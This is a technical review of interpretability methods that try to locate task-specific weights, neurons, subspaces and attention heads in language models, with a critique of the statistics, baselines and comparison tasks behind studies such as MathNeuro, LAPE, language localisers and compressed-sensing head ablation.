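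Zeroing the top Wanda weights for mathematics destroyed performance on GSM8K, RACE and MMLU when no filter was used. With the filter, GSM8K performance still collapsed, but the losses on RACE and MMLU resembled those from zeroing the same number of random weights. In the smallest Llama, the weights left after filtering made up 1.84 per cent of the model with RACE as the comparison task and 1.51 per cent with MMLU, so most of the top 15 per cent of weights for mathematics were also in the top 15 per cent for the comparison task.

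The random weights are a lenient baseline. The selected weights were chosen for their high scores on mathematics, whereas most random weights have low scores, so changing the selected weights disturbs the layers' outputs on mathematics text far more. Some of the drop in GSM8K performance may simply reflect the size of that disturbance.

The tests also differ in form, since GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution over many steps, while RACE and MMLU only require it to choose an option. A model that had lost some of its general ability to write connected text would fail GSM8K but could still pass RACE and MMLU. In one printed example that looks like this kind of failure, the pruned model is asked how much more money a girl needs for a wallet, and it repeats a sentence about a 15-dollar gift until it runs out of space. But the same model writes several coherent sentences when asked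 a medical question from MMLU.

Tests on eight more tasks, none of which were used in the selection, make general damage a less likely explanation. Pruning removed the models' ability on all three mathematical tasks (EGSM, MATH and the multiple-choice MathQA). It mostly preserved performance on the other five: HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, which test everyday reasoning; MuTual, which tests reasoning about dialogue; and perplexity on WikiText. However, MuTual could not have revealed wider damage, because the models scored no better than guessing on it whichever weights Christ and colleagues removed.

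Christ and colleagues take the transfer to other mathematics datasets as evidence that the weights serve mathematical reasoning and not the peculiarities of GSM8K. The transfer does rule out GSM8K's wording as the explanation, but mathematics problems from any source contain more numbers and symbols than the passages in RACE, so channels that carry numerals would have larger norms on all of them. A comparison task full of numbers that needs no calculation, such as looking up prices in a table, would help to distinguish mathematical reasoning from the processing of numerals.

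MathNeuro also works, though less selectively, with a single mathematics problem and a single comparison item. GSM8K performance still collapsed, and the damage to other tasks was smaller than with unfiltered Wanda but larger than with 500 samples. It makes sense that so little data is enough if the method needs only one norm per channel and each prompt supplies many tokens. The result also means that whatever the method detects is present in almost any single problem, so it could be digits as easily as reasoning.

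### Strengthening them instead

Christ and colleagues also multiplied the selected weights by a constant slightly above one. For GSM8K, 1.1 worked best in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, which their abstract reports as a relative gain of 4 to 17 per cent. On MATH, the relative gain was 5 to 35 per cent. Scaling the selected weights did not lower scores on RACE or MMLU, but neither did scaling unfiltered Wanda weights or random ones, so this test provides little evidence about whether the selected weights are specific to maths.

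A gain of three points on a 200-question test is six more correct answers. Christ and colleagues tried several values of the constant and K and reported the best result, which tends to inflate a small gain. Scaling random weights also helped some models, though not consistently. The pruning results are much stronger evidence than the scaling results.

### How often a neuron fires

Other methods score whole neurons. Language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced to find neurons that serve particular languages, ignores the size of the weights and counts how often each neuron's activation is above zero. Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k at which the neuron fires, and divide these rates by their sum to get shares q_k that add up to one. The score is the entropy

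LAPE = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

The entropy is lowest, at zero, for a neuron that fires in only one language, and highest for a neuron that fires equally often in all languages. With three languages, firing rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 give an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, and rates of 0.6, 0.03 and 0.03 give 0.37.

Rates of 0.006, 0.0003 and 0.0003 also give an entropy of 0.37, because dividing by the sum discards the overall level. LAPE therefore selects the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy from among those that fire often enough in at least one language. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, the firing-rate threshold was 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens of at least one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific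 Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a low-entropy neuron can still be shared by several languages and count as specific to each of them.

Christ and colleagues ran LAPE with GSM8K, RACE and MMLU in place of three languages. The results varied from model to model, often with wide confidence intervals, and they take this as a sign that the outcome depends on the sample. Two things probably contribute. First, all three datasets are in English, so many neurons should fire at similar rates on all of them, and those with the lowest entropy may be selected because of small differences that a new sample would change. Second, and more importantly, every token of a Chinese text is Chinese, but only a few tokens of a mathematics problem require a calculation. A neuron that fired only where the model does arithmetic might be active on 5 per cent of the tokens and would fail a threshold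 near one half. LAPE also ignores how strongly a neuron fires, so a neuron that fires equally often on two tasks, but ten times as strongly on one, has the same rate on both.

### Sentences against strings of non-words

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this procedure, known as a localiser, to language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and recorded the output of every transformer block at the last token. A unit here is one channel at one block, so a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 channels has 131,072 of them. For each unit they computed Welch's t statistic:

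t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(v₁/240 + v₂/240)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances within the two sets. They then took the units with the highest values, up to 1 per cent of the total.

Dividing by the variation within each set makes this a very different measure from Wanda. A channel that averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a t of about 22, while one that averages 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of 50, has a t of about 2.2. The localiser's score depends largely on how consistent the difference is, rather than on the size of the activations, so outlier channels don't automatically score higher.

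AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the selected units in ten models and measured performance on three collections of language tests. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1 per cent removed, models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced strings of unrelated fragments, while removing random units left the completion intact or nearly so. Scores fell much further on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive than on two tests of inference between sentences.

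The units are necessary for language tasks, but it is hard to call them specific to language. They respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, yet AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot perform any task given in words, which is how a language model receives every task. Two objections that *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises to an earlier search for a language network also apply here: zeroing units can do harm unrelated to what the units do, and nobody had checked whether language suffered more than other abilities.

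The same procedure worked less well for narrower abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Removing the units had the expected effect in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

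*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found even less evidence of task-specific units. It tested 11 language models and five models that also take images as input, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. Removing the top 1 per cent of units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active 1 per cent. On MATH, removing the least active units did the most harm. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the arithmetic units did more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units.

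The small sample may be part of the problem for theory of mind. Taking the top 1 per cent of units selects more than a thousand in a model of this size, whether or not any of them really distinguishes the two conditions. With only ten stories in each condition, chance alone will give many units a fairly high t-value. For arithmetic, the choice of comparison seems a more likely cause. Units that add numbers should be active on both hard and easy sums, so subtracting activity on the easy sums could remove many of the arithmetic units the test was meant to find.

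### Comparing two models on the same text

In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) run the same questions and answers through two models with a common origin, such as the general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B. For each output channel of each layer, they average the absolute difference between the two models' activations over the answer tokens. They treat the 1 per cent of channels with the largest differences on, say, Arabic science as the channels for Arabic science.

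This avoids a weakness of comparing two tasks within one model, where vocabulary and format change along with the task, because both models receive identical tokens. But a channel that both models use for mathematics in the same way has a difference of zero, no matter how important it is. The method finds where further training changed the response to a kind of text, which may not be where the ability lies.

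Nor does a large difference mean that the weights of that channel changed. If w and w′ are a channel's weights in the two models, and x and x′ are the inputs that reach it, then, leaving aside constant offsets,

w′·x′ − w·x = (w′ − w)·x′ + w·(x′ − x)

The second term comes entirely from changes in earlier layers. In the Qwen pair, only 3.8 to 5.6 per cent of the channels with the largest activation differences in English and Arabic were also among the 1 per cent with the largest weight changes, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that activations reveal important channels that fine-tuning has not trained well. Low overlap would also result from differences inherited from earlier layers, or from outlier channels, where a small relative change is large in absolute terms.

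They describe the channels for different abilities as "naturally disentangled". Their figures for languages partly support this. The lists for English and Arabic mathematics share 25.3 per cent of their channels, though chance alone would give 1 per cent. Their figures for subjects suggest the opposite. English mathematics and English science share 67.6 per cent, and Arabic mathematics and Arabic science share 80.9 per cent. In three pairs of models based on LLaMA-2-13B, the lists for English mathematics, science and code share between 81.8 and 89.4 per cent. With this much overlap, the lists mostly reflect which pair of models was compared, rather than the subject.

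Jin and colleagues also tested whether the channels are useful. The mathematical Qwen model had become worse at science questions in nine languages, averaging 12.3 per cent compared with the general model's 25.5. They moved the selected channels' weights, 4.73 per cent of the model, part of the way towards the general model's values. The science score rose to 16.0, while the score for English and Chinese mathematics fell slightly, from 88.2 to 87.4. Three methods that merge models without using activations scored between 13.0 and 13.4 on science. After a short round of further training, the adjusted model scored 19.2 on science, compared with 16.7 for training without the adjustment.

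The science questions come from GPQA, a test with four options per question, so guessing should give about 25 per cent. The general model did no better than that. Scores of 12 to 19 per cent suggest that many responses contained no valid choice, and the transfer may simply have restored the model's tendency to give one. A second experiment, which combined three LLaMA-2 models, does not test whether abilities are located in specific channels, because the best setting transferred the top 90 per cent of channels for each ability.

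### What the comparison task leaves in

Each of these methods identifies task-specific components by comparison with other tasks, so changing the comparison can change the result even if the model stays the same. If MathNeuro removes the weights used for a reading task, those left can include weights for anything that distinguishes word problems from reading passages, such as numerals, units of money and step-by-step calculation. If it removed the weights used for algebra, those left would relate more to arithmetic. MMLU contains some mathematics questions, so using it as the comparison may remove a few of the weights that MathNeuro is meant to find.

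LAPE scores also depend on which languages are compared, because the entropy is summed over them. If a neuron responds to Cyrillic letters and Russian is the only language in the set that uses them, the neuron's entropy is near zero and it looks specific to Russian. Adding Ukrainian raises the entropy to about log 2, or 0.69. This case is plausible because *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that multilingual models represent script more than structure.

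Subtracting what several comparison tasks use makes the definition of "specific" stricter, but it also discards more of what the target task needs. A weight that helps both to multiply numbers and to parse dates would be removed once the comparison included history questions. The remaining set may be specific and necessary but far from sufficient, because solving a word problem requires reading, which the comparison tasks also use.

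As with the freezing test, it would help to reverse the tasks. This would mean removing the weights that rank high for reading but not for mathematics, and checking that performance drops more on reading than on mathematics. If performance on mathematics collapsed again, mathematics would simply be the more fragile task.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ran a reversal of this kind for English and Chinese in 17 models, choosing neurons by the product of their activation and the gradient. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but in 12 of the 17, removing the English neurons hurt both languages about equally, within the margin of error. The sum of the two effects was positive in all 17 models, so some of their structure does depend on the language. However, the asymmetry between English and Chinese reversed when neuron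 importance was measured another way.

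## Whether two tasks' activation subspaces can be separated

MathNeuro separates two tasks by subtracting one list of weights from another. One can try the same with directions, which can combine many channels. The leading eigenvectors of a task's covariance matrix C span a subspace, which contains all their linear combinations. If two tasks' subspaces were at right angles, one could change what a layer does with the first task's inputs and leave the second task's almost untouched. If the subspaces largely coincide, the leading eigenvectors can't separate the tasks, though other directions might.

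### Subspace overlap and its chance level

Let the columns of U be the k_A leading eigenvectors of C for task A, and let the columns of V be the k_B leading eigenvectors for task B. The matrix UᵀV contains the cosine between every direction in U and every direction in V. The subspace overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, and 0 when the two are at right angles.

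Unrelated subspaces also overlap a little. Suppose that V is random and the layer has d channels. The squared coordinates of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random vector each of them averages 1/d. A fixed subspace of k_A directions therefore captures k_A/d of its squared length on average. V has k_B such vectors, which makes k_A·k_B/d in total, and dividing by the smaller dimension gives

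chance level = max(k_A, k_B) / d

For subspaces of 400 and 200 directions in a layer with 4,096 channels, this is 400/4,096, or about 0.10.

An overlap above this level is weak evidence that two tasks share anything specific. The overlap between random subspaces of this size has a standard deviation of only about 0.0005, so almost any real pair will exceed the chance level by a wide margin. Real activations are also far from random, because they concentrate in some directions whatever the text. If all activations lay in the same 1,000 of the 4,096 directions, two unrelated subspaces of 400 and 200 directions would overlap by 0.4 on average. A better comparison would use two halves of the same dataset to show how high the overlap can go, and several unrelated datasets to show how low it goes in practice.

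### Mathematics problems and harmful prompts

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, used this measure to test whether harmful prompts have their own activation subspace. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 5,000 useful prompts from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 5,000 harmful prompts from each of BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They ran the prompts through a model that its developers had trained to be helpful and safe, a copy fine-tuned on mathematics, and a copy fine-tuned on mathematics mixed with harmful examples.

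At each layer they recorded the activation vector of the last generated token, so each dataset gave 5,000 columns. For each subspace, they kept the fewest directions that together held a threshold share η of the sum of squares. They then varied η and averaged the overlap over layers 65 to 90 per cent of the way through the network.

The activation subspaces of every pair of datasets overlapped more than expected by chance. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, and in some cases useful and harmful prompts overlapped more than the two harmful sets did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a distinct subspace for harmful prompts.

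Comparing the pairs with each other is more informative than comparing them with chance, because directions common to all text raise every pair's overlap. But the datasets differ in form as well as in harmfulness. The two harmful datasets are BeaverTails, which consists of exchanges with an assistant, and ToxiGen, which consists of machine-generated hate speech, while the third consists of mathematics problems. Three datasets also give only three pairs, as in the CorDA heatmaps.

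The measure is also insensitive to small differences. One more shared direction between two 200-dimensional subspaces raises their overlap by only 0.005. A single direction could therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and hardly change the overlap curves. At low values of η, the overlap can instead depend too heavily on the first direction. Because the definition does not subtract a mean from the activations, that direction may be little more than the constant offset that all text shares.

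A high overlap also doesn't mean that the two sets of activations are hard to tell apart. Suppose one dataset's activations cluster around +5 along some direction and another's around −5. Without centring, both datasets have the same leading eigenvector and the overlap is 1, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. The result is therefore evidence against methods that protect or delete a whole subspace, but it provides little evidence about whether a linear classifier could recognise harmful prompts.

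One way to keep that information is to record where activations lie as well as how they spread. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), Shafran, Ronen and colleagues model the residual stream as up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and covariance. Each covariance consists of ten main directions plus independent noise in each channel. They fitted the model to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Two tasks could share the same overall subspace but occupy different regions.

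This would not remove the influence of vocabulary, though. Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the token "National", and others covered broad themes such as films. In Gemma, most regions became narrow as the number of regions grew, so two tasks' regions could easily differ because the tasks use different words.

### Directions that vary more on one task

We can look for directions along which activations are large on task A relative to task B, instead of finding each task's main directions separately. The three-channel layer from the discussion of CorDA, with weights 1, 8 and 9, shows why this helps. Task A again has C_A = diag(100, 4, 1), and task B has C_B = diag(100, 1, 4).

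| Channel | C_A | C_B | WC for task A | WC for task B | C_A / C_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 0.25 |

WC ranks channel 1 first for both tasks, although its activation is equally large on both and so doesn't distinguish them. The ratios pick out channel 2 for task A and, when inverted, channel 3 for task B. The subspace overlap depends on how many directions we keep. It is 1 with one direction per task and 0.5 with two, which is below the chance level of 0.67 for such a small layer.

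Contrastive PCA, a method from general data analysis, subtracts the two matrices. In the form that *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2020) gives, with α for the contrast parameter, it finds the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀC_A v − α·vᵀC_B v

Here each C is divided by its number of columns so that a longer sample does not get more weight. The solution is the first eigenvector of C_A − αC_B. With α = 0, this is ordinary principal component analysis of task A, and a larger α penalises variance on task B more heavily. The usual procedure, described in *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019), first centres each dataset on its own mean. This is a drawback when comparing tasks, because it discards any difference between the two means.

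No single α is correct. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) calls a direction most contrastive if no other direction has both more variance on the target and less on the background. It proves that contrastive PCA recovers all such directions as α varies. In the example, C_A − αC_B has the entries 100 − 100α, 4 − α and 1 − 4α. Channel 1 has the largest entry for every α below 0.97, and channel 2 does for every α above it.

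The subtraction is sensitive to small changes near that boundary. With α = 1, channel 2 ranks first with a difference of 3. If channel 1 were 4 per cent larger on task A, its difference would be 4 and it would rank first instead. A small relative change in a shared outlier channel can therefore outweigh a fourfold change in an ordinary one.

Dividing avoids this. The aim is now to maximise the ratio vᵀC_A v / vᵀC_B v. Since the length of v cancels, we can fix vᵀC_B v = 1 and maximise the numerator. Setting the derivative to zero gives the generalised eigenproblem

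C_A v = λC_B v

and multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ is the ratio itself. To solve it, one whitens the activations with task B's covariance, so that B has equal variance in every direction, and then finds the ordinary eigenvectors of task A. The top solution is also the one that contrastive PCA would give with α equal to the largest λ.

The ratio has a second advantage. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) points out that variance is not an intrinsic property of a network's behaviour, because one can rescale a direction and adjust the next layer to compensate. Suppose we multiply channel 2 by 10 and divide its weight by 10. The layer's output is the same as before, but C_A becomes diag(100, 400, 1), and both the eigenvectors of C_A and the ranking by WC now put channel 2 first. The ratios are still 1, 4 and 0.25. (The ranking by WC^½ doesn't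 change either, which is another argument for it.)

However, the ratio does not involve W. Channel 2 would have a ratio of 4 even if its weight were zero and the layer ignored it. The method finds inputs characteristic of a task, which may be its vocabulary or its template. Showing that the layer uses them requires a further step.

### Small denominators

A ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. If a small sample of task B happened to give channel 3 a variance of 0.01 instead of 4, its ratio would rise from 0.25 to 100, and channel 3 would replace channel 2 as the direction for task A.

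If task B's sample has fewer tokens than the activations have channels, its variance is exactly zero along some directions. Wherever task A's sample varies along one of these directions, the ratio of A's variance to B's is infinite, even if A and B are two halves of the same dataset.

Having more tokens than channels reduces the problem but does not remove it. If two samples come from the same distribution, the true ratio is 1 in every direction. But for independent tokens and 4,096 channels, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated ratios will range from about 0.07 to 14 with 8,192 tokens per sample, and from about 0.5 to 2.1 with 65,536 tokens, the size of the larger samples used for CorDA. Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, so the real ranges should be wider.

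These extremes come from searching over all directions. A ratio of 4 would be convincing for one channel chosen in advance, because 8,192 tokens are enough to estimate its ratio to within a few per cent, but it could be noise for the best of all possible directions. Finding the directions on one part of the data and computing their ratios on another would test this.

The common remedy is to add a constant ε to the diagonal of C_B. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) does this when it looks for directions in which meaning varies a lot and irrelevant features vary little. It then converts the solutions to perpendicular unit vectors, because generalised eigenvectors are usually not perpendicular and computing a subspace overlap requires vectors that are.

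The size of ε affects which channel ranks first. In the example, ε = 1 changes the ratios to 0.99, 2 and 0.2, so channel 2 still ranks first. Above about 3.1, channel 1 does. As ε grows further, the denominator becomes nearly the same in every direction, and the method approaches ordinary principal component analysis.

### Contrasts inside language models

Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, apply the generalised eigenproblem to fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B. The numerator of their ratio is the new task's covariance, and the denominator is the covariance of text generated by the model, which stands in for its training data. At the down projection of layer 15, they found that the eigenvectors of the generated text's covariance did not diagonalise the task's covariance, so the two have different principal directions. During training,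 they shrink the weight updates along directions where the ratio is low.

After training on mathematics, the model scored 17.09 on NQ Open, compared with 16.91 before training, 1.54 with LoRA and 5.91 with CorDA. Its TriviaQA score fell from 52.51 to 49.16. Its WebQS score rose from 5.88 to 11.95, so phrasing probably accounts for some of these scores, as it may in the CorDA results. Like KORE, the method can work wherever the old abilities are located. Kim and colleagues call the numerator "adaptation utility", but it measures how much an update changes the layer's output on the task's text, whether or not the change improves it.

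*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) computes the covariance between queries and keys for token pairs in which a feature is present, and subtracts the same covariance for pairs in which it is absent. The difference gives the subspaces in which an attention head represents that feature. The paper proves that this method recovers the right subspaces in a simplified setting, and confirms the result by intervening on attention heads trained for the purpose. Queries and keys are outputs of the weights, and their match determines where the head attends, so this statistic is closer to the computation than the covariance of a layer's input.

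### Why contrasts give separate sets

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, select individual channels by comparing pairs of texts within each task. They make up to 1,000 pairs for each of seven tasks. In the question-answering and mathematics tasks, both texts in a pair contain the same question, one followed by the correct answer and the other by a wrong one. A channel's score is the share of pairs in which its activation is higher with the correct answer or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger. To steer the model's behaviour, they amplify or weaken at most 100 of the highest-scoring channels while it runs.

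In Gemma-2-9B, very few of the selected channels were shared between tasks, so Feng and colleagues infer that the channels are highly specialised. The seven tasks were three tests of common sense, two of mathematics, avoiding toxic text, and writing answers that people prefer.

However, chance alone would also produce small overlaps. The model has 42 blocks with 3,584 MLP output channels each, or 150,528 channels in total. Two random lists of 100 would share 0.07 channels on average. If two tasks shared two channels out of 100, the overlap would look negligible in a plot but be 30 times the chance level. Without the counts, we can't tell whether the tasks are less related than expected or much more related.

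The choice of channels affects performance. Steering the selected channels raised average accuracy on the five question-answering and mathematics tasks from 78.21 to 83.96 per cent, while steering random channels raised it to 79.08 per cent. Steering each task's channels during the other six tasks would show whether those channels are specific to that task.

Even a reliable contrast may pick out something other than the ability. With 1,000 pairs, the highest score among 150,000 irrelevant channels would be about 0.57 by chance. If "yes" is the right answer to 62 per cent of the questions in a yes-or-no dataset, a channel that only responds to the word "yes" scores 0.62, well above that level, but it would be useless for a task with other answers. The two tasks' lists of channels can therefore be separate because the tasks have different answer words.

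Contrasts produce separate sets where variance finds shared ones because they cancel whatever is the same in both texts of a pair. This includes the question, the template and the massive activation at the first token, which are often the largest things in the data and which a method that ranks by variance keeps. But the contrast also cancels whatever the model does equally for right and wrong answers, including much of the processing needed to read the question. Like MathNeuro's subtraction of one list from another, it leaves only part of what the task requires.

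The remaining directions can account for little of the variance in activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the variance at layer 25 lies along a direction trained to separate true statements from false ones.

In this 2026 paper, the truth direction held only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the variance on three tasks, while the highest-variance direction at right angles to it held 28 to 36 per cent. On two other tasks, the truth direction held 14 and 17 per cent. Ranking directions by variance would therefore make it easy to find for some tasks but place it well down the list for others. Even 0.5 per cent is about 20 times the average share per direction in a layer of 4,096 channels.

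*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a fainter signal in a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear classifier could tell from the model's activations which dataset a text's subject came from, but the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components, and the first ten components together accounted for less than 30 per cent of the variance.

The same activations can make tasks' subspaces look shared or separate, depending on the rule used to select directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six properties of how a model monitors its own work. For each property, it took the difference between the mean activations with and without a change to the prompt. One component dominated all six differences, and the paper interprets it as a sign that the prompt had been modified. But classifiers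 trained on the same properties had almost perpendicular weight vectors, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

Two properties can have nearly parallel mean differences but nearly perpendicular classifiers. Suppose the mean differences are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.99. For normally distributed data with a common covariance S, the best linear classifier has weights S⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference. If S = diag(1,000, 1, 1), the two classifiers have weights (0.01, 1, 0) and (0.01, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.0001. Dividing by the variance suppresses the shared component, as it does in the generalised eigenproblem. Nearly perpendicular classifiers are not strong evidence of separate mechanisms either, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.012.

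### When task features would form separate blocks

Task arithmetic adds together the weight changes from several fine-tuned copies of a model, in the hope that the result can do all of their tasks. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state that the tasks would separate completely if no feature belonged to two of them. They define a feature as an output channel of a layer, and it belongs to a task if the model's final output is sensitive to it on that task's data.

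From this they derive that features of different tasks are uncorrelated over a mixture of the tasks' data. If we order the channels by task, the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs is block-diagonal, with a block of non-zero entries for each task and zeros everywhere else. They further assume that the layer's input channels are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance. The covariance of the outputs then depends only on the weights, and weight vectors for different tasks must be at right angles.

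Liu and colleagues did not show that real models meet the condition, and they write that it "rarely holds" in practice because tasks can rely on the same features. Their evidence for the geometric consequence is that the angles between weight vectors in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, cluster sharply around 90 degrees. But angles between random vectors with 768 entries are also usually within about 2 degrees of 90, so the pattern need not reflect any division between tasks. The assumption about the inputs also fits language models badly, because much of the variance in their activations lies in a few directions and the mean can be large.

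The derivation also has a gap, because it treats a correlation between two features as if changing one would change the other. Suppose two channels always carry the same value, but later layers use only the first for task A and only the second for task B. No feature belongs to both tasks, so the condition holds, but the covariance matrix is not block-diagonal because the channels are perfectly correlated.

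Even if the matrix were exactly block-diagonal, we could not determine from it which block serves which task. A channel belongs to a task because later layers use it for that task, but a channel can vary a lot on arithmetic text even when later layers don't use it for arithmetic.

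## Where the selected parts lie in the network

The positions of the selected weights give a map of where an ability seems to lie in the network. Two published maps that appear to conflict can both be right, because they count different units. A map of weights shows mathematical ability in every block of a model, while a map of attention heads shows that a large part of it depends on five heads. The way each method counts also shapes its map.

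### Mathematics weights in every block

Christ and colleagues counted the weights that MathNeuro selects in each of the 16 blocks of Llama 3.2 1B. MathNeuro selected 1.51 per cent of all parameters when the comparison task was MMLU and 1.84 per cent when it was RACE, and in both cases the counts were roughly equal across blocks. The researchers infer that mathematical reasoning is spread throughout the model's parameters rather than concentrated in a few layers.

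However, the method itself makes an even spread across blocks more likely. MathNeuro takes the top 15 per cent of weights within each layer, so every block puts the same number of weights on the mathematics list, even a block that does nothing for mathematics. Blocks can differ only in how many of these weights are also on the reading list and are therefore removed. The residual stream carries whatever distinguishes number-heavy text from each block to the next, so the even counts may mean only that mathematics problems differ from reading passages by about the same amount at every depth.

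Using one cut-off for the whole model would not solve this, because weights and activations differ in size between layers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Zeroing the selected weights in one block at a time would be more informative. If the ability is spread out, each block should account for a modest share of the damage. Christ and colleagues zeroed the selected weights in all blocks together, so their pruning results don't show which blocks matter most.

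### Ranks across layers in CorDA++

CorDA++ varies the number of selected components between layers according to how quickly each layer's singular values fall off. Yang and colleagues expect some layers to be more sensitive to a task than others and to need more components to hold the ability. They do not report how many components each layer received, so the evidence is indirect. Varying the number raised the instruction-following score from 5.15 to 5.40 out of 10 and also brought gains in question answering. An equal number per layer is apparently not the best choice, but the result does not show which layers matter for which task.

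Even with a full list of the numbers, it would be hard to tell which layers are specific to a task. The score uses activations from only one task, so a layer whose singular values decline slowly on all text would keep many components for every task. Adapter size also depends on the purpose of the training. Layers with a slow decline tend to get large adapters in the training test, which trains the top components, and small ones in the freezing test, which keeps those components fixed. To find layers sensitive to mathematics in particular, one would run the allocation on mathematics and on trivia questions at the same budget and look for layers whose numbers change.

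### Switching off random sets of heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check that uses no activation statistics. They set the outputs of attention heads to zero to find heads whose removal lowers accuracy on a task.

A greedy search for the most important heads is slow. It switches off each head in turn, keeps off the one whose removal lowers the model's score most, and repeats. Finding five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B this way takes 5,120 evaluations. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, recovers a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements if most of the numbers are close to zero. Here, the numbers are the effects of removing each head, and each measurement is the model's score with a random set of heads switched off.

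For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 evaluations on 100 GSM8K problems, each with 2 per cent of the heads (about 20) switched off. Let y_i be the score in run i, and let Φ_ij be 1 if head j was off in that run and 0 if it was on. They then found the effects β_j that minimise

(1/2M) · Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j Φ_ij β_j)² + λ · Σ_j |β_j|

where M is the number of runs and β₀ is the estimated score with every head on. The last term, whose strength λ sets, pushes most effects to zero. This form of regression is called the lasso. The five heads with the most negative effects are the ones selected for the task.

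The formula treats the effect of removing several heads as the sum of their separate effects. It will therefore tend to miss two heads that can replace each other, because the damage appears only when both are off. If each of 100 runs turns off a random 2 per cent of heads, a given pair is off together in 0.04 runs on average.

One hundred runs is also very few. Bair and colleagues balanced the sets so that each head was off about equally often, or about twice in 100 runs. There is nearly a one in five chance that some other head was off in exactly the same two runs, and the regression cannot then tell the two apart. They compared the results with a search that removes every head, one at a time. On average, 100 runs recovered half of that search's top two heads and a third of its top five, while 300 runs recovered 67 per cent of the top two and 53 per cent of the top five. Bair and colleagues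 say the figures are low because only two heads matter much for this task, so the order of the rest is mostly noise.

The saving is smaller than the reported figure of up to 50 times, because that figure does not count the search for good settings. Trying all nine recommended combinations of run count and share of heads takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 needed to remove each head once.

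### Five heads and four capabilities

Bair and colleagues tested mathematics with GSM8K and code with MBPP, a set of short programming problems. They wrote their own prompts for swearing and rhyming. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, averaged over three runs, when they removed its five selected heads. The figures in brackets give the loss as a share of the original score. The swearing score is a count of swear words relative to the intact model, so its original value is always 100. The last column gives the largest average loss on four general tests (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU) when they removed any one of the four sets of heads.

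| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 (52%) | 11.7 (20%) | 80.0 | 18.3 (28%) | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 (62%) | 10.4 (23%) | 36.0 | 20.1 (30%) | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 (69%) | 6.9 (21%) | 73.0 | 32.7 (79%) | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0 (100%) | 32.6 | 30.1 (53%) | 2.6 |
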